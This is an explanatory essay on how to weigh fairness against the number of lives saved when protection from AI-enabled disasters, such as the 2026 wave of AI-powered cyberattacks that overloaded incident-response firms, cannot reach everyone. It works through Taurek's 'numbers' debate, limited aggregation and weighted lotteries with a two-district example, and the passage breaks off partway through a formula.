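# Fairness and the number of lives saved in planning for AI catastrophes

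## When only some people can be protected from an AI catastrophe

AI systems can help cause large disasters, for example by automating cyberattacks or helping someone engineer a disease, and they can also help prevent them. Protection against such disasters tends to run short, so someone has to decide who gets it, and the plan that saves the most lives may leave out the same group every time. This raises the question of whether fairness should limit such plans and, if so, how many more deaths would be acceptable as a result. A mild version of the problem arose in the autumn of 2026, when security firms reached capacity during a surge of AI-powered cyberattacks and began turning victims away.

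### Black October

Security professionals call the month "Black October". Hackers were using freely available agentic tools, which let an AI model carry out a long operation with almost no human direction. On 21 October, governments in Europe took websites offline after researchers used AI to find old flaws in PHP, a programming language used by many websites. On 29 October, hackers stole $6 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance.

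That same day the Israeli firm Sygnia ran out of staff. Sygnia does incident response, which means finding out how intruders got into a network, removing them and getting the systems running again. *Overwhelmed Cyber Firms Turn Away Hack Victims as AI-Powered Attacks Surge* (2026), a Reuters survey republished by Claims Journal, reports that Sygnia turned away an American firm facing a ransom demand, a cryptocurrency company and a number of European companies. Guy Segal, Sygnia's chief executive, said the firm rejected as many victims that day as it had from January to June. The American firm tried to pay the ransom, but the gang replied that it was too busy and asked the firm to wait.

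Most of the 16 incident response, technology and insurance firms in the survey reported a sharp rise in breaches in October, and many put it between 30% and 100%. Kroll logged 72% more incidents than a year earlier, LevelBlue 60% more and Booz Allen Hamilton 27% more, while Cisco's volume was more than double its own average for 2026. The firms used different baselines, and those that sell incident response have some reason to publicise the demand for it, so the direction of the figures is more trustworthy than their size.

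It is much less clear how many victims went without help. EconoTimes' *Incident Responders Report Capacity Strain; Research Tracks AI Intrusions* (2026) relays an NBC News report in which executives at Mandiant, CrowdStrike and Kroll said some organisations had failed to get emergency help. NBC gave no count, and Segal's comparison is a ratio with no underlying number.

The reporting is clearer about how firms chose whom to help. Many organisations pay a security firm a retainer, a standing fee for help when they need it. The insurance broker Marsh said that clients with retainers may get priority, while those without may get help on a "best-efforts" basis, if there is capacity. *AI 助長駭客攻擊暴增 美資安巨頭防線告急拒接新客戶* (葉, 2026), a Taiwanese summary of foreign press coverage, says that firms were serving contract clients first and refusing new ones. So firms chose roughly by who had already signed a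 contract. Honouring contracts is understandable, but this rule ignores how many people depend on the victim, so a hospital without a retainer would wait behind a cryptocurrency company that had one.

Some firms dispute this account. Rapid7's October count was up 41% on the year, but its vice president Christiaan Beek was wary of claims that AI-boosted hackers were overwhelming defenders. He said that lower-level intrusions were spiking while severe incidents had stayed level. Sophos and Huntress told Reuters that their counts were flat year on year. EconoTimes adds that the reports of strain do not show that AI explains the workload, and cites a Google study that traced most successful intrusions to human mistakes and organisational weaknesses. But that study used investigations from 2025, so it has little bearing on October 2026.

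Responders can also be overloaded when the number of incidents stays flat. Sophos's billable hours rose 23% while its incident count did not change, which suggests that each case took more work. Sabin (2026), in *The humans burning out on AI's cyber frontlines*, reports something similar from Palo Alto Networks, where investigations that one consultant could once handle now need teams of five to 20 people and even the firm's subcontractors are fully booked. Whether AI caused the overload matters a great deal for preventing the next one, but the shortage alone raises the question of whom to help.

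### What counts as a catastrophe, and what runs short

An *AI-driven catastrophe* is an event with mass death or the collapse of essential services, caused or made possible by AI systems or their misuse. Black October was not one, as the reporting describes thefts, ransoms and websites offline, but no deaths. It is still a useful example because security companies did ration protection, and the attacks had begun to reach organisations that many people depend on. Kobie (2026), in *Security companies are turning away would-be clients because they lack the capacity*, reports that the British prime minister said a November attack on the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays state benefits, had used AI.

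Something worse is plausible. In *CTO at NCSC Summary*, a weekly digest, Whitehouse (2026) collects forecasts from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, where he is technology chief. The centre thinks it "highly likely" that by 2028 someone will have used AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on the country's critical infrastructure. It also thinks attackers are likely to use AI to exploit known weaknesses in the old technology that such infrastructure still runs on.

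A measure gives *partial protection* when it protects some of the people at risk and not others. Nearly every real measure does this. For instance, Whitehouse also reports that the British government offers small and medium-sized businesses 75% off the cost of a new basic security certificate, until the end of March 2027 or until the money runs out. If the money runs out early, only the businesses that applied first will get the discount.

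*Aggregate survival* is the total number of people expected to survive under a policy, whoever they are. A planner who cares only about aggregate survival will choose the policy that maximizes it. A *fairness constraint* is a rule that forbids some ways of distributing protection even when they would save more people. One example is "No district may go without any chance of protection." A rule that favors the fairer of two plans only when they save equally many people doesn't count, because it never reduces the number of people saved.

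Goods run short for different reasons, and more money would relieve some shortages faster than others. Protective AI, meaning AI used to prevent or limit such harm, is scarce partly because developers restrict who may use the strongest models, since a model that finds software flaws for repair can also find them for attack. Repair crews are scarce because people take years to train. Marsh said incident volumes were growing faster than firms could hire and train, and false alarms take up the time of existing staff. Sabin describes a team at the security firm Armadin that spent days sorting through hundreds of supposed exploits, many of which did not work. The reasons for the remaining shortages come from ordinary disaster planning, not from writing about AI. A vaccine against a new disease has to be developed, and factories then produce it in batches. Masks and other protective equipment run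 short because everybody wants them in the same week and few buyers keep a stock. Shelter has a fixed number of places, and builders cannot add many once the danger has begun. One shortage can also cause another. Many vaccines need refrigeration, and in early November 2026 the EU's cybersecurity agency issued a joint statement on cyber incidents in refrigeration systems.

### Two districts and the price of fairness

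A made-up example shows how fairness can conflict with saving the most lives. Suppose 600 people live in a district called North and 200 in one called South. An attack is coming that will kill everyone except those who are protected. Protecting a person in North takes 1 unit of some scarce resource, such as repair crews' time. Protecting a person in South takes 3 units, perhaps because South's hospital and waterworks run on older software. Only 600 units are available.

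Spending everything on North saves all 600 people there and nobody in South. No other plan saves as many, because protecting one person in South takes as many resources as protecting three in North.

Now suppose the planner wants everyone to have the same chance of being protected. The stock is enough to give each person a 50% chance, which means protecting 300 people in North with 300 units and 100 people in South with another 300. This saves 400 people.

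Between these lies a *floor*, a minimum chance of protection that everyone must have before the planner uses the rest to save as many as possible. Write *f* for the floor, as a fraction. Guaranteeing it in South means protecting 200*f* people there, which costs 600*f* units. The remaining 600 − 600*f* units protect as many people in North. The total is

(600 − 600*f*) + 200*f* = 600 − 400*f*.

With a floor of 25%, 450 people survive in North and 50 in South, or 500 in all.

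The *price of fairness* is the expected number of lives lost by following a fairness constraint instead of saving as many as possible. Here it is 400*f*.

| Plan | Saved in North | Saved in South | Total | Price of fairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North only | 600 | 0 | 600 | 0 |
| 25% floor | 450 | 50 | 500 | 100 |
| Equal 50% chance | 300 | 100 | 400 | 200 |

Under the 25% floor, 100 more people die than under the North-only plan. This net figure can mislead because it combines 150 more deaths in North with 50 fewer in South. Each North resident's chance of survival falls from certainty to 75%. With a floor of *f*, that chance is 1 − *f*, so a floor that covers everyone cannot exceed 50%, because North would then fall below it.

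How much a floor reduces the number of lives saved depends on two empirical facts, the number of units needed to protect a person in South and the size of the stock. If protecting a person in South takes *c* units, a floor that the stock can meet reduces the number of lives saved by 200*f*(*c* − 1). This reduction is zero when *c* is 1, but when *c* is 9, a 25% floor means losing 400 of the 600 lives that the stock could have saved. If *c* were any higher, the stock could not give both districts a 25% chance. With a stock of 750 units, the planner could protect all of North and have 150 units left, enough for 50 people in South at three units each, so the plan that saves the most lives would already meet the 25% floor.

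In a real emergency nobody would know these numbers so exactly. If one investigation takes five people and another takes 20, the staff needed to help an organisation varies fourfold, and the number of people who rely on it is uncertain too. Any estimate of the price of fairness would be uncertain for the same reasons. The example also covers only one attack. If attacks keep coming and South remains harder to protect, a planner who only counts survivors will pass over South each time. The old software that makes South harder to protect may itself be the result of earlier decisions not to spend money there.

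### Three complaints that people run together

Someone in South could object that the North-only plan saves too few people, that it saves the wrong people, or that the wrong body made the choice. Answering one of these objections may not answer the others.

Someone who complains that the North-only plan saves too few people is objecting to the size of the stock. No distribution of 600 units will save more than 600 people, so the remedy is more units, which in the case of Black October meant more trained responders. When the same complaint is made about a plan with a floor, it is an objection to the floor. The 150 people in North who lose their protection under the 25% floor can point out that the stock would have covered them and that they lost their protection because of a rule.

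The complaint that the wrong people were protected still applies when the total supply of protection is as high as it can be. It is about how that supply is divided, and a fairness constraint is meant to address it. An organisation that Sygnia refused on 29 October could accept that the firm was working at full capacity and still ask why a retainer should decide who gets help.

The question of who chose is about *legitimacy*. A rule or body is legitimate when people have reason to accept its decisions even when they lose by them. In October private firms decided whom to help, largely by contract. If a public authority had drawn up the same list under published rules, the refused organisations would have been no better defended, but they would have had less reason to complain about who chose. By contrast, a government set and published the terms of the British discount on security certificates,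 so there is little reason to object to who chose. A business owner who heard about the scheme after the money ran out might still think that first come, first served was a poor way to choose.

Much of the public argument about rationing seems to go wrong when officials answer "why not us?" by describing how carefully they followed the procedure or by promising more supplies next year.

### Extinction risk, fairness and a gap between them

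An older dispute between researchers in *AI safety* and *AI ethics* is relevant here. Safety researchers mostly study the danger that very capable AI systems escape human control, possibly causing human extinction, while ethics researchers mostly study harms from present systems, such as bias, disinformation and loss of privacy. Some ethics researchers think talk of extinction draws attention away from their concerns. *AI and the falling sky* (2024), a paper in the *Journal of Medical Ethics*, argues that the headline-grabbing nature of extinction risk diverts attention from immediate threats, including the question of how to share AI's risks and benefits fairly. The paper argues for taking extinction risk seriously alongside these other concerns.

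Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, asks whether attention to AI safety really crowds out AI ethics. It does if the total amount of attention is fixed. But alarm about extinction might also make people care more about the effects of AI in general, and AI ethics could benefit from some of that concern. Häggström, a mathematician who places his own work mostly on the safety side, cites two early studies. Grunewald examined various measures of attention and resources after extinction risk filled the news in the spring of 2023. The results suggest a substantial net gain for AI ethics over the rest of that year, but many other things changed in those months, so they are weak evidence about cause. In an experiment by Friedrich, people who had first read or heard about AI safety concerns showed more support for tackling problems in AI ethics. Häggström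 calls neither study conclusive, but they at least put the burden of proof on those who are sure that the crowding-out happens.

Both studies concern ethics as a whole, so even a firm result would not show whether anyone is asking who gets protection in a catastrophe. That question falls between the two fields because it is about fairness, which ethics researchers study, in the kind of event that safety researchers worry about.

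Very little writing addresses the question as a whole. News reports on Black October describe who went without help, but they don't discuss how many lives it would have been worth giving up for a fairer rule. Philosophers have argued for decades about whether to save the larger number, but their examples mostly involve drugs and lifeboats. The best evidence on what we give up by following fairness rules comes from medicine, where COVID triage (deciding whom to treat first, or at all, when treatment cannot reach everyone in time) and the allocation of donor organs have produced data. Most of what anyone can now say about AI-driven catastrophes is therefore borrowed from those fields, and some of it will fit badly. For example, a ventilator keeps one patient alive at a time, while a repair crew that restores a hospital's network may keep hundreds alive, or none if the hospital could have managed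 on paper for a week.

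## Whether there is a duty to save the larger number

Counting lost lives as a drawback of fairness assumes that it matters how many people survive. Nearly everyone believes that it does, but Taurek (1977), in *Should the Numbers Count?*, argued that the size of a group is not in itself a reason to save it rather than another. If he was right, a planner who saves 400 people instead of 600 violates no moral requirement by doing so. Most philosophers think he was wrong, but they have found this surprisingly hard to prove.

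### One drug and six patients

Taurek imagines that he owns a small supply of a drug that six people need to survive. One of them, David, needs all of it, while each of the other five needs only a fifth. The usual view is that, other things being equal, he must give it to the five, because five deaths are worse than one.

He first supposes that he knows and likes David, and that the five are strangers. Many people who hold the usual view also think he may save David. But his liking David doesn't make David's death a worse event than anyone else's. If the badness of five deaths created a duty, a mere preference could hardly cancel it. If the five had signed a contract for the drug, nobody would think his fondness for David released him from it. So either it is wrong for him to save David, or he never had a duty to save the five.

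To show that it is not wrong to save David instead of the five, Taurek first supposes that the drug belongs to David. David may keep it and live. If someone tells him that five deaths would be worse than his, he can ask "Worse for whom?", since each of the five would lose a life and so would he. Taurek then assumes that a third party with no special obligations may do for David's sake whatever David may do for his own. So if the drug belongs to such a third party, its owner may give it to David. The owner's liking for David explains this choice but isn't what makes it permissible, so an owner who doesn't know David has no duty to save the five either.

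The bridging premise is the easiest part of the argument to attack. *Innumerate Ethics* (Parfit, 1978) applies it to a choice between one stranger's life and another stranger's arm. If the second stranger may keep his arm rather than save the life, then on this premise a bystander may also save the arm and let the first stranger die. Taurek accepts that result, but most people would not. The two choosers differ in an obvious way, since the second stranger would lose his arm by saving the life, while the bystander would lose nothing. An official handing out protection from a public stock is in the bystander's position.

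His other argument doesn't need the premise. If a fire threatened six equally precious objects, Taurek would rescue five rather than one, because the five together are worth more to him. But a person's death matters to him because of what that person loses, and nobody among the five loses more than David does. Five deaths do not add up to a larger loss for anyone, just as many people's mild headaches do not add up to anyone's migraine. This seems true, but it doesn't settle whether a rescuer has a stronger reason to help the five, since a rescuer who cares about each of them separately still has five people to care about.

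If he could treat either one stranger or five others, he would toss a coin, so that each of the six has a 50% chance. He thinks this best expresses equal concern for them. On average three people would survive, compared with five if he treated the five. He would also toss a coin if the choice were between one person and fifty. He presents this as what he would do and doesn't say that everyone must.

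### Whether one more person breaks a tie

The best-known reply comes from T. M. Scanlon and from Frances Kamm, who returned to it in *Aggregation and two moral methods* (Kamm (2005)). They try to explain the duty to save more people without treating several deaths as one big loss. Doggett (2009), in *What Is Wrong With Kamm and Scanlon’s Arguments Against Taurek*, lays out their reasoning with three patients. If Alan alone needs some medicine, a rescuer who can easily give it to him must do so. If Bob needs it too and there is only enough for one, the reasons to save each man balance, and the rescuer may save either. Suppose Christine then falls ill, and Alan needs all the medicine while Bob and Christine need half each. If the rescuer may still choose Alan, Christine's arrival seems to have changed nothing, as if her life had no weight, and that would be unfair to her. So her presence must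 be able to break the tie, and the rescuer must save Bob and Christine.

Doggett replies that Christine does make a difference on Taurek's view. Before she fell ill, nobody had to do anything for her. Now the rescuer may save her, and must do so if he saves Bob. The view that the rescuer must save the larger group can treat an added person in much the same way. If Diane joins Bob and Christine, the rescuer already had a duty to save that group, so Diane changes only who gets into the boat. If that gives Diane enough consideration, it is hard to see why Christine is owed more.

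He also asks what "balancing" means. It might be a procedure that rescuers go through, but then its outcome is as certain as a rigged ballot's, and doctors who simply count heads would be doing wrong. Perhaps the reasons to save Alan and Bob cancel out, leaving the reason to save Christine. That would mean Christine's illness removes the reason to save Bob, which is very odd. The most natural reading is that the reasons to save Bob and Christine add up to something stronger than the reason to save Alan. But Taurek denies that reasons add up this way, so assuming that they do doesn't answer him.

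Adding reasons also leads to trouble in a case that Doggett calls Finger. Fred and George will both die without a medicine, and there is only enough for one of them. George needs slightly less than Fred, so treating him would leave enough to save Helga's finger. If reasons add up, the reasons to help George and Helga together outweigh the reason to save Fred, so the rescuer must let Fred die to save a finger. Kamm agrees that this is wrong and says it would fail to respect Fred. She then has to explain why Christine's life counts when Helga's finger does not, and how large a loss must be to count. Doggett thinks she has no good answer and concludes that a rescuer may save the smaller number.

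That last step is less convincing than the criticism. The belief that two deaths matter more than one may be more secure than any theory of how reasons combine, and people can reasonably keep it while such a theory is still unfinished.

### Whether equality favours either side

Parfit ended his reply to Taurek with a slogan: "Each counts for one. That is why more count for more." Taurek, though, thought that equal concern supported his own view. Muñoz (2024) argues in *Each Counts for One* that it favors neither view, and compares the two to voting rules. Under majority rule, two voters can swap ballots without changing the result. Social choice theorists call this property *anonymity*, and it is what makes the rule treat voters as equals. A rule that requires unanimity is also anonymous, because everyone has the same veto. Saving the larger group resembles majority rule, while Taurek's view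 resembles unanimity, since no group, however large, can outvote one person whose life is at stake.

Of the two voting rules, only majority rule is *responsive*, meaning that one voter's change of mind is enough to break a tie. The balancing argument requires responsiveness, because Christine has to break the tie between Alan and Bob. But equality doesn't require it, since a two-thirds majority rule treats voters equally even though one voter's change of mind may not break a tie. So to get from "each counts for one" to "more count for more", Parfit needs responsiveness as a further premise, which Taurek can reject.

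Kamm offers a different argument to avoid this problem. Saving Bob and Cait is better than saving Bob alone, because it is better for Cait and worse for nobody. Saving Bob alone is exactly as good as saving Al alone. So saving Bob and Cait must be better than saving Al. Muñoz says that Taurek can reject the substitution of Al for Bob, because even though losing Al is no worse than losing Bob, the two men are not interchangeable the way two ten-dollar bills are. Muñoz still finds Taurek's view "extreme, bordering on incredible", but he conjectures that no argument from neutral premises will settle the matter.

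*Save the Five* offers what looks like a counterexample to that conjecture. Six people will end up on two islands, five on the larger and one on the smaller. A die rolled yesterday decided who goes alone, but nobody knows the result, and the rescuers must send their one ship now. Suppose they could instead choose, separately for each person, between saving that person only if their number came up, which gives a one-in-six chance of survival, and saving them only if it did not, which gives five in six. Switching anyone from the worse chance to the better one changes nothing for the other five. So the rescuers should choose the better chance for all six, which amounts to sending the ship to the larger island. The only premise is that rescuers should raise a person's chance of survival whenever doing so changes nothing for the others.

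A follower of Taurek could accept this but say that the duty disappears once the rescuers know who is where. The paper's reply is that learning the lone person's name, or even seeing a photograph, seems far too little to cancel a duty to save five. Knowing all six people deeply might cancel it, but rescuers rarely do. So the numbers count when the people are strangers. This seems to be the best argument against Taurek, because it starts from concern for each person separately, as he does, and never adds up losses.

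### Cycles and missing rankings

Other critics try to show that people who refuse to take numbers into account contradict themselves. In *Skepticism about Saving the Greater Number*, Otsuka imagines four people who have lost the use of all their limbs, and a rescuer with three pills. Each of the first three people would regain both arms from one pill and gain nothing from further pills. The fourth would regain one limb per pill. The rescuer has four options.

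| Pills for the fourth person | Others who regain both arms | Limbs the fourth person regains |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 0 | 3 |

Suppose the rescuer compares people only one against one and prefers to help whoever stands to gain more. By that standard, each row is better than the row below it, because one pill restores two limbs to somebody instead of one limb to the fourth person. But the bottom row is also better than the top row, because it restores three limbs to one person and nobody in the top row regains more than two. The rescuer gives no weight to the fact that three people in the top row regain two limbs each. So whichever row the rescuer picks, another is better.

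Taurek can avoid this problem because he doesn't think a bystander must prevent the larger of two harms. Otsuka acknowledges this reply but finds it even less believable than ignoring numbers. In *Don't Count on Taurek*, Cohen examines a milder reply from Kirsten Meyer. She argues that if two people are equally badly off and both stand to gain something serious, neither has the stronger claim, so the rescuer has no reason to prefer one row to the next. Cohen responds with a case in which two people are falling into volcanoes and one would suffer far more than the other. Both harms are serious, but it seems clear whom to save. *Pairwise Comparison and Numbers Skepticism* (Hsieh, Strudler and Wasserman, 2007) defends one-against-one comparison and calls the threat of intransitive choices illusory.

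Otsuka also concedes that ordinary opinion produces a cycle too. In one example, the first of 26 buttons spares one person an afternoon of excruciating pain, and each later button spares twice as many people a slightly milder pain. Each button seems better than the one before, but most of us would rather press the first than the last, which spares about 34 million people an afternoon of the mildest pain. Otsuka suspects that this cycle depends on mistakes about very small differences and may be easier to repair. Even so, a cycle is weaker evidence against Taurek's view if nearly everyone's views produce one.

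A related objection appeals to *transitivity*, the principle that if one outcome is at least as good as a second, and the second is at least as good as a third, then the first is at least as good as the third. Muñoz (2022), in *The Many, the Few, and the Nature of Value*, shows how Taurek's view conflicts with it. On that view, saving Aaron alone is as good as saving Betty, and saving Betty is as good as saving both Aaron and Alex. But saving Aaron alone is worse than saving both Aaron and Alex, because it lets Alex die for nothing. The philosopher Weyma Lübbe proposed ranking saving Aaron alone below saving Betty, which would restore transitivity. Muñoz replies with a case in which the rescuer could save up to three people on one side or up to two on the other. In that case, the conflict arises among three options that all waste somebody's life, so Lübbe's proposal does not resolve it.

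His own reply on Taurek's behalf gives up transitivity and explains why it fails. Value might have a separate dimension for each person, so that saving Aaron scores (1, 0) and saving Betty scores (0, 1). One outcome would then be better than another only if it were better for someone and worse for no one. This view is coherent, but it would be of little use in planning for a disaster, because nearly every plan saves someone whom a rival plan leaves out, and so almost no two plans could be ranked.

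### Limits on adding up claims

Most people would save many people from a lifetime in bed rather than one person from death, but would save one person from death rather than any number of people from a headache. *Limited aggregation* is the attempt to hold both judgments. A *claim* is a person's own moral entitlement to be helped, as opposed to a general reason for helping them. Many weaker claims can together outweigh a stronger one, but only if each is close enough to it in strength. Mann (2026) calls this the Relevance View, and calls a weaker claim "relevant" to a stronger one if it is close enough to count.

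Voorhoeve (2014) gives the standard version of the view in *How should we aggregate competing claims?*. *On Limited Aggregation* explains that, on this view, a person's claim is stronger the more they stand to gain and the worse off they would otherwise be. A claim is relevant if it is strong enough compared with the strongest claim competing against it, and the rescuer should satisfy the greatest sum of relevant claims.

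Limited aggregation still favors saving the larger group when deaths compete with deaths, because everyone's claim is about equally strong and so every claim is relevant. It therefore wouldn't protect South in the two-district example, since it only protects people from being outweighed by trivial harms. During a wave of cyberattacks, the limit would matter more in choosing between kinds of harm. If one repair team could restore either a hospital's network or a bank's website, no number of customers locked out for an afternoon could outweigh a patient's life. But the claims of people in a city left without heating for weeks in winter could be strong enough to count against the patient's.

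Risk makes the view much harder to apply. Suppose ten people will almost certainly die without help, ten million others each face a 1-in-100,000 risk of death, and the planner can help only one group. Without help, the expected number of deaths is about 10 in the small group and 100 in the large one. If the planner judges claims *ex ante*, by the chances people have beforehand, each of the ten million has a tiny claim, which may be too small to be relevant when others face near-certain death. In that case the planner saves the ten and accepts about 90 more expected deaths. If the planner judges claims *ex post*, by who actually lives or dies, the large group has about a hundred expected claims against death and the small group has ten, so the planner protects the large group.

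Norcross (1998) argues in *Great harms from small benefits grow* that ordinary judgment favours the larger group in such cases. People accept that it is better for one person to die than for five million people each to run a one-in-a-million risk of dying, which would kill five of them on average. They also accept that it is better for five million people to run that risk than for them all to have a headache for a day. Together, these judgments imply that one death is better than five million headaches, which limited aggregation denies. Its defenders must reject one of these steps, though each looks reasonable on its own.

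Repeated choices make the problem harder. Lazar, in *Limited Aggregation and Risk*, points out that it seems acceptable to run a low enough risk of one death to spare enough people a headache. If we make that choice often enough, somebody will surely die, yet continuing still seems permissible. Wu (2021), in *Aggregation and Reductio*, responds to Joe Horton's argument that partial aggregation gives unacceptable verdicts when there are risks and several decisions. Wu shows that the same problem arises without risk, and blames the principles that connect a series of choices. That may rescue partial aggregation, but a government preparing for many attacks still has to decide whether to judge its measures one at a time or together. If the government discounts each person's claim by the small probability of harm and then ignores the claim as irrelevant, it will neglect the precautions that protect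 large populations.

### What changes when millions are at risk

Even with a million people on one side, Taurek would toss a coin, because each of them still loses one life. Many readers will find his view impossible to believe in this case. Cohen notes that John Sanders and Rob Lawlor let numbers decide only when the difference is huge, so a rescuer might toss a coin for one against five but not for one against a million. This fits many people's intuitions, but nobody has fixed the threshold it requires, so a planner would be unsure whether to toss a coin between plans that save 500 and 600 people.

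The balancing argument ignores scale in the opposite direction, since one extra person decides which group to save even when the choice is between a million people and a million and one. In a real catastrophe the estimates would be off by thousands, so a duty that depends on one person would rarely help anyone decide whom to save.

Scale does affect how deaths can cluster. If the ten million people in the earlier example each face an independent 1-in-100,000 risk of death, about a hundred of them will die. If their risk comes from a single attack that would kill them all, there is a 1-in-100,000 chance that everybody dies, and otherwise nobody does. The expected number of deaths is the same. Whether the second prospect is worse depends on whether catastrophe aversion, a preference for avoiding very many deaths at once, is justified, which the dispute about adding up losses does not settle.

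Whether the public owns a resource matters more than how many people it could save. Taurek considers a Coast Guard captain whose ship lies midway between a large crowd at the north end of a volcanic island and a handful of people in the south. He grants that the captain may have a duty to sail north. The ship belongs to people with equal claims on it, and they could all have agreed beforehand to save as many as possible, since none of them knew where they would be when the volcano erupted and this policy gave each of them the best chance of rescue. Vaccine stockpiles and publicly paid repair crews are much more like the captain's ship than like a private supply of a drug, so even Taurek could let numbers count in much of disaster planning.

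### Fairness to the people left out

That justification fails when people know in advance where they will be. Taurek changes the story so that most islanders live in the north and a few in the south, and everyone is asked to help pay for the ship. Under a policy of saving the larger number, the southerners would pay the same as the northerners for a worse chance of rescue. They might agree to it as the best they could get, but they would hardly think it gave their interests equal weight.

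South in the two-district example is in a similar position, except that it loses because each resident takes more units to protect. David loses for the same reason, since he needs five times as much of the drug as anyone else. In practice, a rule of saving the most people often favours those who take the fewest resources to save. *Save the Five* may show that a planner shouldn't be influenced by a stranger's name or address, but its argument doesn't remove the complaint. The planner cannot tell people in South that the North-only plan gave them their best chance of survival, because it gave them none.

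In a passage that Doggett quotes, Scanlon says that deciding by numbers is not unfair to the person left to die, because the importance of saving that person "has been fully taken into account". Doggett also reports that the philosopher John Broome disagrees. On Broome's account, saving the larger group outright is unfair, because fairness requires giving everyone an equal chance of being saved. Someone could accept the duty to save more people and still agree with Broome that those who got no chance were treated unfairly, since a duty can override a valid complaint.

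Scanlon's answer is more persuasive for a single emergency than for a series. Muñoz defends majority rule as a way of treating people equally, but he mentions the objection that members of a persistent majority may have more real power than everyone else. He thinks this objection relies on controversial ways of measuring power, and adds that persistent majorities don't arise in one-off rescues. They could easily arise in a long series of cyberattacks. South would lose every time, and telling its residents that each person counted for one in each decision is a rather weak answer.

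An official might reply that South has done well from other public spending. Taurek despairs of finding a clear argument in this reply, though in a real case someone could check whether South had done well. He also says the southerners might hold out for a more equal policy for the ship, a lower contribution, or some benefit from elsewhere. Only the more equal policy would reduce the number of people the ship saves.

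## Lotteries for protection that cannot reach everyone

Under the North-only plan, people in South have no chance of survival. A lottery would give them a chance, but some people in North who could have lived might then die. Whether a lottery is worth that risk depends partly on what makes lotteries fair. Broome gives a detailed account of this, which also explains why it can be right not to hold a lottery.

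### Claims and chances

Broome thinks that fairness requires us to satisfy people's claims in proportion to their strength, so people with equal claims should be treated equally, and someone with a weaker claim should get less but still something. Piller, in *Treating Broome Fairly*, stresses that fairness in this sense is always a comparison between people. Suppose two patients have equal claims to a single dose of a drug. Giving it to either of them treats them unequally, so the only perfectly fair option is to give it to nobody. This would be *levelling down*, which means making people equal by taking from the better off without benefiting anyone, and no sensible doctor would do it. Tossing a coin is fairer than simply picking a patient, because both have the same chance beforehand, but it is less fair than throwing the dose away, because one patient still ends up with the dose and the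 other with nothing.

In one passage Broome calls a chance of getting the good a "surrogate satisfaction" of a person's claim. Some critics, including Henning (2015) in *From Choice to Chance?*, took him to mean that a lottery divides the dose by giving each person an equal chance of it. They objected that a chance of getting a drug is no substitute for the drug. Henning also doubts that we have to hold lotteries in such cases at all. Piller thinks the critics misread Broome. On Piller's reading, the coin toss partly meets the requirement of fairness but leaves the loser's claim wholly unsatisfied.

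Unfairness can be outweighed because fairness is only one of the things that matter. A person's claim also gives others a reason to satisfy it, regardless of how they treat anyone else, and it is better to satisfy more claims than fewer. In *Kamm on fairness*, Broome (1998) argues that when a rescuer can save either five people or one, tossing a coin is the only fair procedure, but the rescuer should save the five without tossing it because the greater good of saving them overrides fairness. He offers no formula for deciding when the number of lives outweighs the unfairness, so a planner who applies his theory still has to judge which matters more in each case.

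Proportional chances look odd when claims differ greatly. Brad Hooker imagines one person who needs a medicine to save her life and another who needs it to save his little finger. If her life matters a thousand times as much, proportionality would give him about a 1-in-1,000 chance of the medicine. Hooker thinks it completely fair to give it to her without a lottery. Piller agrees about the case but doesn't think it refutes Broome. If proportional chances would be 51% and 49%, giving the weaker claimant no chance would be quite unfair, and little would go wrong if he won. If they would be 90% and 10%, ignoring the weaker claim would be a smaller wrong, and letting it win would be a much larger one. So a weighted lottery is fair overall only when claims are of similar strength.

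### Three reasons to draw lots

An official might draw lots because people have equal claims, because a draw keeps out bad reasons such as prejudice and favouritism, or because it is quick and hard to corrupt. Broome relies on equal claims, and thinks even a well-informed and unbiased expert would draw lots if she understood fairness.

These reasons can support different procedures. Suppose a repair crew can restore power to only one of two hospitals before their generators fail, and each has 50 patients in danger. The agency has always served hospitals in alphabetical order. That rule takes no time to apply, and neither a bribe nor an official's dislike of one of the directors can affect the result. But the hospital that comes later in the alphabet has no chance of getting the crew, either now or in the next attack. Only the appeal to equal claims explains why the agency should draw lots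 instead.

Now suppose that 50 patients at one hospital will die without the crew, while 50 at the other will only have to wait for minor operations. The claims are no longer close to equal, so fairness doesn't require a draw. A coin toss would still be better than the official's judgment if he would otherwise send the crew to the second hospital because his brother works there. Speed can also conflict with protection against corruption. An official alone in an office can toss a coin in a second, but nobody could check the result, and the generators might fail while he gathers witnesses.

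*We Should Not Use Randomization Procedures to Allocate Scarce Life-Saving Resources* (Fumagalli 2021) argues that the usual arguments justify lotteries in fewer cases than their defenders think. Fumagalli would usually give the resource directly to whoever has the strongest claim. That is right for the second pair of hospitals, but it is less helpful in a pandemic, where thousands of patients may have claims that no doctor could rank with confidence.

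### Drawing between North and South

In the two-district example, 600 units can protect either all 600 people in North or all 200 in South. If the planner tosses a coin between the districts, the result is 600 survivors or 200, so 400 on average. If the odds follow the size of the districts, North wins 75% of the time and South 25%. The average is then

0.75 × 600 + 0.25 × 200 = 500.

The planner could also draw names one at a time and protect each person drawn until the units ran out. The 800 people would need 1,200 units in all, or 1.5 each on average, so the stock would cover about 400 of them, and everyone would have roughly a 50% chance of being protected.

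| Method | Chance in North | Chance in South | People saved | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North only | 100% | 0% | 600 | 600 |
| Coin toss between districts | 50% | 50% | 600 or 200 | 400 |
| Names drawn one at a time | 50% | 50% | about 400 | 400 |
| Draw weighted by district size | 75% | 25% | 600 or 200 | 500 |
| 25% floor | 75% | 25% | 500 | 500 |

The weighted draw gives each person the same chance as the 25% floor does and saves the same number of people on average. Which one a planner can use depends on the kind of protection. Vaccine doses go to individuals, so a planner can set aside enough for 50 people in South and draw names for them. But if the 600 units are the hours a crew needs to repair one district's waterworks, no plan can protect just a quarter of South. Only a draw between the districts can then give its residents a 25% chance.

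The drawback of the lottery is that it may save the smaller group when the planner could have saved the larger one. One time in four, 600 people in North die and 200 in South live, even though the planner knew before the draw that protecting only North would save three times as many. The lottery saves 500 people on average, whereas the floor saves 500 every time. So even someone willing to save 100 fewer people for the sake of fairness has a reason to prefer the floor wherever protection can be divided among individuals.

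Weighted draws are at least much cheaper than coin tosses when the groups differ greatly in size. Suppose a rescuer can save either a group of *m* people or a smaller group of *n*. A coin toss costs (*m* − *n*)/2 lives on average, which grows without limit as the larger group grows. A weighted draw costs

*n*(*m* − *n*)/(*m* + *n*),

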